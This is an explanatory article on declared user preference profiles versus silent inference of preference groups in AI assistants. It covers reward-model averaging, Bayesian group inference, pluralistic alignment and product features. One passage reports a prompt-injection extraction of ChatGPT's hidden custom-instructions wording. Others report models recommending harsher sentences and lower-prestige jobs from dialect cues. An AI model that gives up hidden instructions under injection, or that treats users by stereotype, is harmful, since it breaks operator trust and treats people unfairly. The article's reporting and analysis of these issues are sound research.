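# User-Declared Preference Profiles and Silent Inference of Preference Groups

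## Two ways an assistant learns what a user prefers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. People bring them tax forms and broken code, but also questions whose best answer depends on who is asking, such as whether to leave a job, how to mourn, or what a grown child owes an ailing parent. Even a plain medical question can need different answers for different people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two users who want to know the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who needs anatomical detail and treatment protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical background who needs simple steps in plain language.

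An assistant can learn what a user prefers in two ways. The user can tell it, for instance through custom instructions, a text field for standing guidance that the assistant receives in each chat. A declared profile is everything a user has deliberately told the system about themselves or about how it should answer. In silent inference, the system works out the user's traits or group from their text and behavior and acts on the result without telling them. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system derives from behavior and context. It describes explicit preferences as informative but sparse, and that scarcity is a large part of why developers use inference.

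### Why one averaged answer fails

Developers could also give everybody the same answer instead of learning what each user prefers, and standard training already tends to do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second program that predicts those choices by scoring each answer, and train the assistant to write answers that score well. Thousands of people may supply the comparisons, but the reward model gives each answer one score regardless of who asked the question.

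In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that this serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of the people comparing answers like directness and 40% like nuanced caveats, training pushes toward directness and the 40% get a worse assistant. A user in the minority on both formality and level of detail is poorly served on both. Where preferences form clusters, the average can fall between them and suit almost no one.

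Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) state this objection mathematically in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who is choosing. They prove that, given unlimited data, a reward model trained on such choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot's users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

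A Borda count reflects which option each person prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 1 to the fifth of users who have low incomes, while everyone else loses 0.1 by reading something they don't need. Including it raises average benefit by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12, but the answer that includes it still loses four comparisons out of five, so the information is left out.

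Measurements suggest a wide mismatch between what people prefer and what models write. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among answers that expressed different values. They then classified the answers of 21 language models to the same prompts. People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one.

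In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much it helps to know a user's tastes. They took about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers, and fitted a model of how much users value accuracy, length, formatting and other features. They then simulated different ways of choosing among ten language models' answers. Choosing by the prompt alone beat the best single model 54% of the time, and choosing by both the prompt and the user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. These wins are simulated, newer models have since overtaken the ones used, and the results mostly concern accuracy and style, so they may not carry over to advice about faith or family. On a subset of 100 prompts, describing the user's tastes in the best model's instructions did about as well as choosing among all ten, with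 a 68% win rate. Once a system knows a user's preferences, acting on them is fairly easy compared with finding them out.

### Preference groups and pluralistic alignment

One person's chats rarely contain enough evidence to learn what that person prefers. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason that systems fall back on groups, as film and shopping recommenders have long done. If many users share a preference, evidence about some of them helps predict what the others want. A preference group is a set of users who tend to want the same kind of answer. Demographics or values can define it, or an algorithm can find it as an unnamed statistical cluster in people's choices. Membership may also be brief. Xie and colleagues point out that people who open a therapy chatbot may all want it to act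 like a good therapist, even if they want something different from an assistant an hour later.

Demographic groups differ in what they like. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk with pairs of anonymous models, drawn from a set of 28, and pick the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

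How much a demographic label reveals depends on the question and the group. The World Values Survey (2023), a long-running international poll, asked people in China in 2018 whether children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. 62% agreed strongly and another 36% agreed. Among Chilean respondents, 24% agreed strongly, 41% agreed, 18% took neither side and 14% disagreed. A system therefore learns much more about a user's likely view of this duty from knowing that the user is Chinese than from knowing that the user is Chilean.

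Assistants sometimes handle such labels badly. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas, several of them about family duty and marriage, to three leading assistants on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict, with the largest gap, 1.85, for Nigeria. The assistants erred in the opposite direction for Japan, treating Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people report being. The sizes of these gaps are rough estimates because each dilemma was matched to a single survey question, such as one on attitudes to divorce for the arranged-marriage dilemma. Still, the Japanese result suggests that adding country labels may not fix the averaged answer, because a model can know a user's country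 and still misjudge what people there value.

An assistant can also group users by their values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) build profiles from a 57-item questionnaire that scores a person on 19 values, such as tradition or independence of thought. They warn that methods aimed at whole populations risk stereotyping by assuming that a group's members are alike. Conflicts between values are common enough to matter, appearing in 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot users.

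This work is part of a wider research program called pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of preferences. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging treats human variation as noise when it is information, and they define three forms of pluralism. If a user asks whether to move back home to look after a parent, a model with Overton pluralism sets out all the reasonable answers. A model with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from whichever perspective someone specifies, such as family duty. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as some population would, which is more useful for simulating an opinion poll than for advising someone.

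Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that any such claim must name the people whose preferences define success. In their invented example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses the two probabilities. The model matches the population's overall rate of 50% exactly but is badly wrong about both groups.

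Researchers disagree about whether adapting to one person counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a kind of steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighboring problem, because predicting one user's wishes does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Group inference involves both problems. The assistant answers one person using an estimate of what a whole group wants, so it can misjudge the person and misrepresent the group.

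### What the user stated, and what the system extracted or concluded

A system can have three kinds of information about a user: what the user stated as guidance, facts extracted from the user's words, and conclusions that go beyond those words. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write to her manager for sick leave. Suppose she has also written in her custom instructions that she likes short drafts. She stated that preference deliberately, to guide the system. From her request, the system can extract the fact that she is asking her manager for sick leave, and ChatGPT's saved memories hold facts of roughly this kind. The system can also infer things she never wrote, about her role at work, her relationship with her manager and her health.

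Monteiro and colleagues built software that carries out the last two steps and displays the results. In their example, Alice says she woke up with a fever again and that she can send a client handoff that night. The software infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while sick, and also flags a possible ongoing health problem.

Alice can check an extracted fact against her own message, but not a conclusion, which rests on outside knowledge about workplaces, illness and the sort of people who write such emails. Group inference also produces conclusions. Even when a user openly writes "I am from India", the idea that they want advice about family duty is still a conclusion.

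How far a system goes beyond the user's words is separate from whether it tells the user what it has inferred. In disclosed inference, the system draws the same conclusion about Alice but shows it to her, so that she can correct or refuse it.

### Inferring a group with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the confidence that a conclusion about a user's group deserves. For a group g and a text x, it is

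p(g | x) ∝ p(x | g) × p(g)

The prior, p(g), is the share of users who belong to group g, which serves as the system's estimate before it has read anything. The likelihood, p(x | g), is the probability that a member of the group would write this text, x. Multiplying the two for every group and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior, p(g | x), which is the probability that this user belongs to group g given what they wrote.

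*Agentic-Priors* (2026) notes that the posterior equals the prior when there is no evidence about a user. A system that always picks the most probable group will therefore treat every new user as a member of the largest one. Bayes' rule then multiplies in the likelihood of each new piece of evidence, and Bose and colleagues use this form of the rule to sort users into types from their answers to a few questions.

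A language model may not reason this way, but the rule shows what perfect reasoning could achieve. *BayesBench* (2026) used real film ratings to fit four types of viewer, from fans of dark and gritty films (12% of users) to lovers of arthouse and classic cinema (42%). Even with known groups and correct priors, an exact Bayesian calculation identified the right type only 82% of the time after 20 ratings, compared with 25% for a random guess.

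### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice between asking and inferring works. A user asks an assistant about caring for an aging parent. Group A, which makes up 40% of users, wants advice that starts from family duty, while group B, the other 60%, wants advice that starts from individual choice. The user's message mentions what relatives expect. This cue appears in 30% of messages from group A and 10% of those from group B, so it is three times as likely in a message from group A.

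Among 1,000 such users, 120 of the 400 in group A write the cue, as do 60 of the 600 in group B. Group A therefore accounts for 120 of the 180 messages with the cue, so the posterior for A is 120/180, or 67%.

Suppose an answer scores 1 if it fits the user's group and 0 if it doesn't. A generic answer that briefly covers both starting points scores 0.6 with every user. The assistant can also ask which approach the user would like and then fit the answer to it, which scores 1 minus 0.1 for the trouble of the extra question.

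| What the assistant does when it sees the cue | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Gives the generic answer | 0.60 |
| Silently fits the answer to group A | 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0 = 0.67 |
| Asks, then fits the answer | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |

Silent fitting does better than the generic answer but worse than asking. It would beat asking only if the assistant were more than 90% confident, because the chance of a wrong guess must be smaller than the penalty for asking a question. A second cue, independent and equally informative, would raise its confidence to 86%, and a third would raise it to 95%. But real cues overlap. Someone who mentions relatives' expectations may also mention living with them, and an assistant that counts these as independent evidence will be overconfident.

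Horvitz worked out this kind of calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, at Microsoft Research in the late 1990s. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, went ahead if it was above a second, higher threshold, and asked the user if it was in between. Both thresholds varied with circumstances, since an unwanted action is more disruptive when, for example, the user is concentrating on something else.

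The average score doesn't show how unevenly the errors are distributed between the groups. Suppose the assistant never asks and always serves the likelier group. When the cue is missing, that is group B, with a probability of 66%. Of the 1,000 users, 660 get a fitting answer, up from 600 if the assistant had treated everybody as B. But 280 of the 400 people in group A never wrote the cue, so 70% of the minority get the wrong kind of advice, compared with 10% of the majority. Gârbacea's complaint about averaging still applies here, though in a milder form.

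If the user answers the question once and the assistant reuses the answer over ten relevant chats, the penalty for asking falls to 0.01 per chat and the score rises to 0.99. The assistant would then have to be more than 99% sure of its guess for silent inference to score higher. A full written profile takes more work, so suppose its penalty is 0.5. Used once, the profile scores 0.5, which is worse than the generic answer, but over ten chats it scores 0.95 in each.

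That arithmetic holds only if the declared profile continues to fit the user. Preferences shift with the task. Bose and colleagues observe that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. If the profile suits only 85% of the ten chats, its score drops to 0.80, and a system that infers preferences anew from each message does better once it guesses right more than 80% of the time.

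The other inputs are just as open to dispute. Asking may score less than 0.9, since assistants can ask badly. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to draw out preferences led to answers that fit users worse than generic ones did. A misfit may also score below zero. If a lecture on family duty would hurt the wrong reader enough to score −0.5, silent fitting falls to 0.5, below the generic answer.

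### Four views and five measures

Much of the disagreement about what assistants should do is about these inputs, and there are four views. The first is that users should write their own profiles. The second is that assistants should be allowed to infer preferences without asking, because most people will never declare much. The third is a compromise in which assistants still infer preferences but show users the result and let them change it. The fourth is that assistants should not adapt to groups at all and should give the same answer to the same question, whatever group the user belongs to.

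The worked example compares its options only on accuracy and effort. Accuracy is how often the answer fits what this particular user wanted. Effort is the time and attention the user spends getting such an answer, whether by writing a profile, answering questions or correcting bad guesses.

The 60 members of group B who wrote the cue got advice about duty without knowing why, and neither number measures this. Transparency is the degree to which users can find out that the system adapted an answer to them and what it assumed about them. Control is their power to correct, delete or refuse that assumption and have later answers change accordingly. Auditability is the degree to which people other than the user, such as a regulator, an outside researcher or the company's own staff, can reconstruct afterward what the system assumed about a user and how that changed the answer. It also includes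 their ability to check whether some groups get worse answers than others.

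## The case for profiles that users write themselves

The simplest way for an assistant to learn that someone wants advice rooted in family duty is for that person to say so once, where the assistant will find it again. In late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users do this. People who favor declared profiles want assistants to rely mainly on them when adapting answers. Their case is stronger on transparency, control and auditability than on effort, because users have to describe what they want, and there is little public data on how many do.

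### What users can declare

ChatGPT's custom instructions field holds 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words) on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on other plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Claude has an account-wide field called Instructions for Claude. In *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, Anthropic suggests filling it with preferred methods, common terms and typical situations. Claude users can also write separate instructions for a project, a workspace for related chats.

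Gemini users in Google's office apps can save a list of separate instructions, up to 1,000 per account according to the news site Android Authority. In September 2026, Google extended the list from Docs to Gmail, Drive, Chat, Slides and Sheets (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). Employers' administrators have no control over it. The French company Mistral, by contrast, recommends custom instructions to whole teams in *Set custom instructions*, so that everybody gets the same terminology and formatting. Such a profile records the organization's preferences, which may not be the user's.

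A user can also ask an assistant to remember something during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". The first is an instruction, but the second is only a fact, and Gemini still has to infer how it should affect its responses. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude users can say "remember this". However, Claude and ChatGPT also save memories without being asked.

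When a user asks ChatGPT to remember something, the older memory system, which OpenAI now calls legacy saved memories, stores it as one item on a list. The newer system, described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, continually updates a broader summary of the user. Some users can switch back to the older system.

Choosing a personality takes the least work. OpenAI offers a default and six presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In one example, a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour. The Efficient answer is that they are assuming intent from silence, while the Friendly answer offers reassurance that this is how brains fill in blanks. The menus in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* then let users set warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji to more, default or less. Claude has comparable presets called styles,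 and users can make new ones from samples of their own writing.

These menus cover only manner. None of ChatGPT's presets concerns family duty, faith or any other value, so users who want their values reflected have to write them down.

### What reaches the model, and what outranks it

A language model keeps nothing from one chat to the next, so the product has to insert the declared text into the model's input. In 2023, on the day custom instructions launched, a developer known as swyx extracted from ChatGPT the hidden wording OpenAI first used to do this. Willison reproduced it in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. The model received the user's profile in every conversation, along with a warning that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and an instruction to "quietly think about" how closely the current request related to it.

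OpenAI has presumably revised that wording since, but it still illustrates a limit on what users can inspect. Users could read their own profile but not the sentences around it, which advised the model to disregard the profile most of the time.

According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini similarly determines for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. A declared preference can therefore have no effect if Gemini classifies it as irrelevant.

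A user-written profile can also be overridden by someone else's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. Fixed safety rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, then instructions from the developer (a business that builds a product on the model, often called the operator), then instructions from users, and finally defaults that context alone can change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly has the model trust operators more than users by default.

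Custom instructions come from the user, so they would ordinarily have the user's rank. If a bank limits its chatbot to banking, a user's declared wishes about family advice will not change that. (OpenAI provides no programming interface for custom instructions, so the bank's chatbot would not normally receive them.) When two instructions have the same rank, the later one wins, so a request typed today overrides a custom instruction written last year.

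OpenAI lets its models adjust tone and style to context, but only an explicit instruction can change their defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company argues that this keeps any such change "transparent and legible". Under this rule, a user can ask for a question to be argued entirely from one religious tradition, but a system that has only guessed the user's religion should not slant its answer.

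### Reading, correcting and moving a profile

ChatGPT users can edit or delete their custom instructions at any time, and data exports include them. OpenAI's help page is inconsistent about which chats an edit affects. According to one passage, edits apply immediately to existing chats, but according to another, they affect only future ones.

Saved memories take more work to remove because the user has to delete both the memory and the chat it came from. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Claude users can open each topic in memory and rewrite or delete it, and their exports include everything in memory.

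Users also need to know when an assistant has used their profile. ChatGPT may list sources under a personalized answer, though OpenAI warns that the list can omit things that shaped the answer. Google labels answers that used saved information but admits that the label sometimes appears by mistake. Google also lets some users regenerate an answer without personalization. This is more revealing, because comparing the two versions shows roughly what the profile changed.

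Users can take a plain-language profile from one company's assistant to another, so the effort of writing it benefits more chats. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can paste into a rival assistant to get a list of everything it has stored, in their own words where possible. The import feature is still experimental, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work, which matter most for advice about faith or family.

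Anthropic does not log members' edits to their own memories, even on its Enterprise plan, so an outside auditor investigating a biased answer from March may find only the profile as it stands in June. OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories on some plans, which would help.

### Why supporters prefer declaration

The argument begins with who has authority over a user's preferences. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes how shopping and video sites have long profiled their users as strings of numbers, tuned to predict clicks and purchases. Users rarely know what is in these profiles and can only nudge them, for instance by clicking "less of this". With an assistant, people can say what they want in ordinary language, such as nothing emotionally intense this week, or a quiet hotel near a venue instead of a photogenic one.

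Liu and colleagues propose a user-controlled intent layer that would hold stable facts about a person along with temporary goals, exclusions, trade-offs for particular situations, and limits on what the assistant may do. It is meant to record how people wish to be served, which can differ from what they are like. This distinction is the strongest part of the case for user-written profiles, although the paper is a position paper and reports no experiment.

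A woman from a country where most people put family duty first may want advice that starts from individual choice, because everyone around her already gives her advice based on duty. Statistics about her country can't reveal this preference, and her messages may suggest the opposite because they will be full of what her relatives expect. She is the only reliable source, and she can state the preference in a single sentence.

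Another argument is that users can easily find errors in a declared profile. In the 2026 OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user called Deltarune complained that automatic summaries lose exceptions and priorities that people had saved on purpose. Others agreed. One had used saved memories as a settings file and could find and fix any that were wrong or out of date. With the summary, this user could no longer tell known facts from inferences. Another worried that the summary would reduce a detailed record of conditions and medicines to a line about insomnia and sleep medication. An OpenAI employee replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories and passed the complaints on.

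These users' complaints show how an error becomes harder to trace once a system has rewritten what the user declared. The complaints are not evidence of what most people want, because these users are unusually committed and several rely on ChatGPT for their work.

The last argument for declared profiles is that they do not use group statistics. In the earlier worked example, an assistant that always followed the more likely group's preferences gave most of the minority the wrong advice. A declared profile cannot cause this error, but it does not help people who never write one.

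### How many people write one

Nobody outside AI companies seems to know how many people fill in custom instructions. *Offscript* (2025), which introduces a tool for checking whether models obey such instructions, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people use them than to which prompts work. OpenAI could count the ChatGPT users who fill them in. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written partly by its staff, charts those users separately from the rest.

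Older software gives reason to doubt that many users will write a profile. In 2011, the usability researcher Jared Spool described how his firm had collected several hundred people's settings files for Microsoft Word and found that fewer than 5% had changed any setting. This was an informal exercise, and a box asking how you'd like to be answered is more inviting than a word processor's options menu. But it is one of the few attempts to examine people's actual settings instead of asking people about them.

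In the worked example, the average score for declared profiles depends on how many users write one. Suppose some users write a full profile and use it for ten chats, scoring 0.95 in each, while everyone else gets the generic answer and scores 0.6. If 17% of users write a profile, the average across all users is 0.66, the same as for silent inference. If only 5% do, the average is 0.62.

Now suppose the assistant instead asks every user one question and reuses the reply for ten chats. Asking lowers each user's score by 0.01 per chat, even for those who ignore the question and get the generic answer. The table uses the same invented scores to show what share of users must cooperate for either approach to match silent inference.

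| Users for whom silent inference is right | Share who must write a profile | Share who must answer one question |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 17% | 18% |
| 80% | 57% | 53% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |

The required shares are similar, but the share is easier to reach with a question in the chat, which every user sees, than with a settings page, which users see only if they look for it.

People do customize chatbots when that is their task. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) gave participants a platform for building their own support chatbots. About 22 people, judging by the number of sessions, created 118 personas, between 1 and 13 each. They had agreed to take part in a study of customization, so the result is weak evidence that the average person with a tax question would do the same.

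Satisfaction ratings from people who customize an AI may also overstate how well the customization works. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) describes earlier research in which users who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and forgave its failures more readily, so someone who has spent twenty minutes on a profile may rate a mediocre answer generously.

### Asking through questions and examples

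Writing on a blank page may be the hardest way to declare a preference. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared it with other methods in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), covering three areas: article recommendations, moral judgments and rules for valid email addresses. Some participants wrote their preferences as free text, and others labeled ready-made examples. A language model interviewed the rest, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or borderline cases it invented for them to decide. The researchers then tested how well a model could predict each person's decisions on new cases from what that person had supplied.

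The interviews often produced better predictions than free text or labels did. Participants also found them less effort and said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. These results suggest that a better profile need not take the user more effort.

Researchers have since trained models to ask better questions. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues rewarded a model for questions that led to good answers for a simulated user. After two rounds of training, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Simulated users don't lose patience or quit, so this result measures the value of good questions but not whether people would be willing to answer them. Badly chosen questions can still backfire, as in the evaluation that Bose and colleagues cite.

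Choosing between examples can be quicker still. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats each person's taste as a mixture of a few basic tastes learned from many people. About ten choices from a new user are then enough to estimate the mixture. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the standard answers of GPT-4o, then a leading model, 67% of the time. The user supplies the evidence knowingly, but the result is a row of numbers, which is much harder to read and correct than a sentence.

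Work on recommender systems suggests that using readable profiles need not reduce accuracy much. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders for Language- and Item-based Preferences*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) collected written descriptions of people's tastes in films and lists of films they liked. For people with little viewing history on record, a language model using only the descriptions was competitive with standard methods that used the lists.

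### Preferences that are stale, unspoken or false

Profiles become outdated. Someone who asked for blunt answers during a job search may not want them after a bereavement, and is unlikely to think of updating the profile then. Users seem aware of the problem. In *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), a small study of controls for tone, style and length, several participants asked for separate settings for each chat or type of conversation. Claude's project instructions partly meet this need, as does Google's switch for turning personalization off in a single chat. Liu and colleagues propose recording how long each part of a profile should last, so that temporary preferences don't become permanent.

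Other preferences are hard to describe. *Offscript* cites a study by Clark and colleagues of prompts shared on Reddit, which found ten recurring difficulties in how people tell assistants how to find and present knowledge. Many people also recognize what they like only when they see it. One participant in *From Prompting to Partnering* valued being able to adjust the tone of an answer after reading it. Such a correction also declares a preference, and it is much easier for the user than foreseeing the problem.

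Even a clear statement may express only one side of a person. Liu and colleagues point out that people have both appetites and rules meant to restrain them, and ask which version of the user an assistant should serve. A user who writes "never comfort me, just give me the facts" may mean it as self-discipline and regret it at two in the morning. Supporters of declared profiles can reply that an assistant should not quietly overrule the rule, but can ask the user whether it still applies.

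Users can also lie. A teenager might claim to be 30, or someone might claim to be a nurse to get information about doses. This is a serious problem when a claim unlocks something, and a profile is poor evidence for granting that access. OpenAI's ranking limits the damage, because safety rules, including those that vary with a user's age, take priority over anything the user writes. People can also fake the cues that silent inference relies on. Users have little to gain by lying about most of what a profile contains, such as a wish for short answers or for advice that takes religion seriously, and those who do lie mainly get worse answers.

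### Reducing the effort

Supporters have three replies to the objection that profiles are too much work. One is to shorten the form. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's 57-item questionnaire would take nearly five minutes at an assumed five seconds an item, which is reasonable for an assistant someone will use every day but far too long for a single question. Ten comparisons would take less time. Choosing a personality takes only seconds, but it reveals nothing about the user's values.

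Another reply is that if the default answer suits most people, only the rest need to declare their preferences. This works for length and emoji, but less well where people's values differ, because the default there is the averaged answer, and the people it serves worst have to do the extra work of declaring what they want.

The most promising reply is to ask the user a single question when their preference would change the answer. Anthropic already does something like this with sensitive subjects. By default, Claude does not save memories about topics such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics. The first time it declines to save a memory for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user allow such memories. The user can then make the choice when it matters, without having to find a settings page. A wrong guess about someone's group is also most likely to offend on these subjects.

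However, the notice covers only whether Claude may remember. The assistant in the worked example would have to recognize that it is worth asking whether the user wants advice that starts from duty or from choice, and then ask. If an assistant asks too rarely, people get the generic answer, and if it asks too often, they learn to ignore its questions.

Companies could settle much of the dispute with data they probably already hold. The basic figures are the share of regular users who have filled in their custom instructions, broken down by age, language and country, and how often people revise them. Outside researchers can collect some of this data. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers guided ChatGPT users through their settings and asked how many memories they had. They also invited people with empty custom instructions to fill them in on the spot, so a survey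 of ordinary use would have to record what people had already written before inviting them to add anything.

Finding out whether writing a profile is worth the effort would take an experiment, because uptake alone would not show it. A company would need to randomly assign consenting new users to a blank instructions field, a ten-item questionnaire, a single question asked when it matters, or inference from their messages, and follow them for several months. It would need to count the time users spent correcting bad guesses as well as writing. Users would also have to compare answers without knowing which method produced them, since people who have built a profile tend to forgive its failures. The company would need to break down the results by group too, because a good average could come entirely from confident writers who enjoy describing themselves.

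## The case for inferring preferences without asking

People who never open a settings page still hint at their preferences through their wording, the questions they ask and the answers they want redone. Supporters of inference think assistants should use these hints without asking.

An assistant can infer a user's preferences without asking in three ways. Cues in a conversation can shift a language model's answer directly. A preference model trained on many people's choices can match a new user with people who made similar choices. A memory system can write a description of the user from past chats.

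### How a cue in the prompt changes the answer

Cues in a conversation can affect a language model's answer without anyone building a feature for it. The model turns the conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer until it has a probability for every possible next word, so anything in the conversation can affect the result. If a user mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, that changes the activations and therefore the probabilities of the film titles the model might recommend. No separate component works out who the user is and then adapts the answer. The model learned these associations by predicting human writing, where clues to a writer's background help predict what comes next.

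*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) investigates how ChatGPT's answers differ with the political views it infers the user has. The paper uses the usual term, implicit personalization, for a model changing its answer because of cues about who the user is when the user hasn't said.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) measured the effect on film recommendations. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of conversations matched by topic. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a hint of a race, gender or age group, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference. In the other, neutral details replaced the hints. Neither version named the group, and both ended with the same request for five films.

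The researchers tested hints about nine groups on five fairly small models. The hints significantly changed the recommendations for seven groups on three of the models, six on another and four on the last. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations on every model. Hints that the user was White didn't change them on any, possibly because the models' default recommendations already resembled those they would give a White user.

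The changes could be large. In a related test on Llama-3-8B, where the user's messages also hinted that she was a woman, replacing hints that she was White with hints that she was Black raised the share of films stereotypically associated with race by 26 percentage points, or more than one film in a list of five. However, these conversations contained far more hints than most real ones do, and larger models may react differently.

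Yan and colleagues also traced the effect inside the models. They compared activations for the two versions of each conversation, at the layers through which the hints influenced the output. For the groups whose recommendations changed most, a bigger difference in activations generally went with a bigger change in the recommended films, with a correlation of up to 0.87. When the researchers removed this difference while the model was writing, the hints had less influence, at least on some models and for some groups, so the difference helps cause the change.

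Different cues to the same group can have different effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions about personalization and bias. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise finds that the gaps between groups depend on the cue, and that very explicit cues have stronger effects than subtle ones. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to use the name on a user's account, even if the user never types it, when past-chat referencing is on and the name seems relevant.

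Vocal cues seem to matter less. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that take speech as input and found that they made limited use of what a voice reveals about age and gender. They mostly reproduced the behavior of the text models they were built on.

A cue can also change an answer in ways unrelated to what the user wants. Yan and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which dialect alone led models to propose harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and to match speakers with less prestigious jobs. The models had learned what people associate with a group, which is different from knowing what its members prefer.

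### How training finds hidden groups

A developer can learn what groups prefer by training a model on people's choices instead of asking them, even if nobody has labeled the groups. But ordinary training on pooled choices tends to lose the minority's preferences. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained two small models on conflicting preferences using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. As training continued, the models moved steadily toward the answers the majority preferred and, on the minority's pairs, increasingly toward the answers the minority had rejected.

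*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) sets out the simplest alternative, in which every user belongs to one cluster and everyone in a cluster has the same preferences. The system starts without information about how many clusters exist or who belongs to each. *MoPLEx* (2026) describes a common way to find such clusters. The program assigns each person to the cluster whose model best predicts their choices, refits each cluster's model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until little changes.

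Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, treat each user as a blend instead of a member of one cluster. Their reward model gives every answer several scores, and each user has a set of weights that combines those scores into one. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. If R(x, y) is the list of scores for answer y to prompt x, and wᵢ is the list of weights for user i, that user's reward is

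pᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · R(x, y)

Training learns the scores and everybody's weights together. For each comparison it takes the user's reward for the chosen answer, y⁺, minus their reward for the rejected one, y⁻, and penalizes small or negative gaps. The objective is

minimize over R and all wᵢ: Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ ℓ( wᵢ · [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)] ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The inner sum covers user i's nᵢ comparisons. Dividing by nᵢ keeps people who made hundreds of choices from counting more than those who made ten. It does not help small groups, because a taste that few users share still adds little to the total. Since the number of scores is limited, training may not produce one for that taste.

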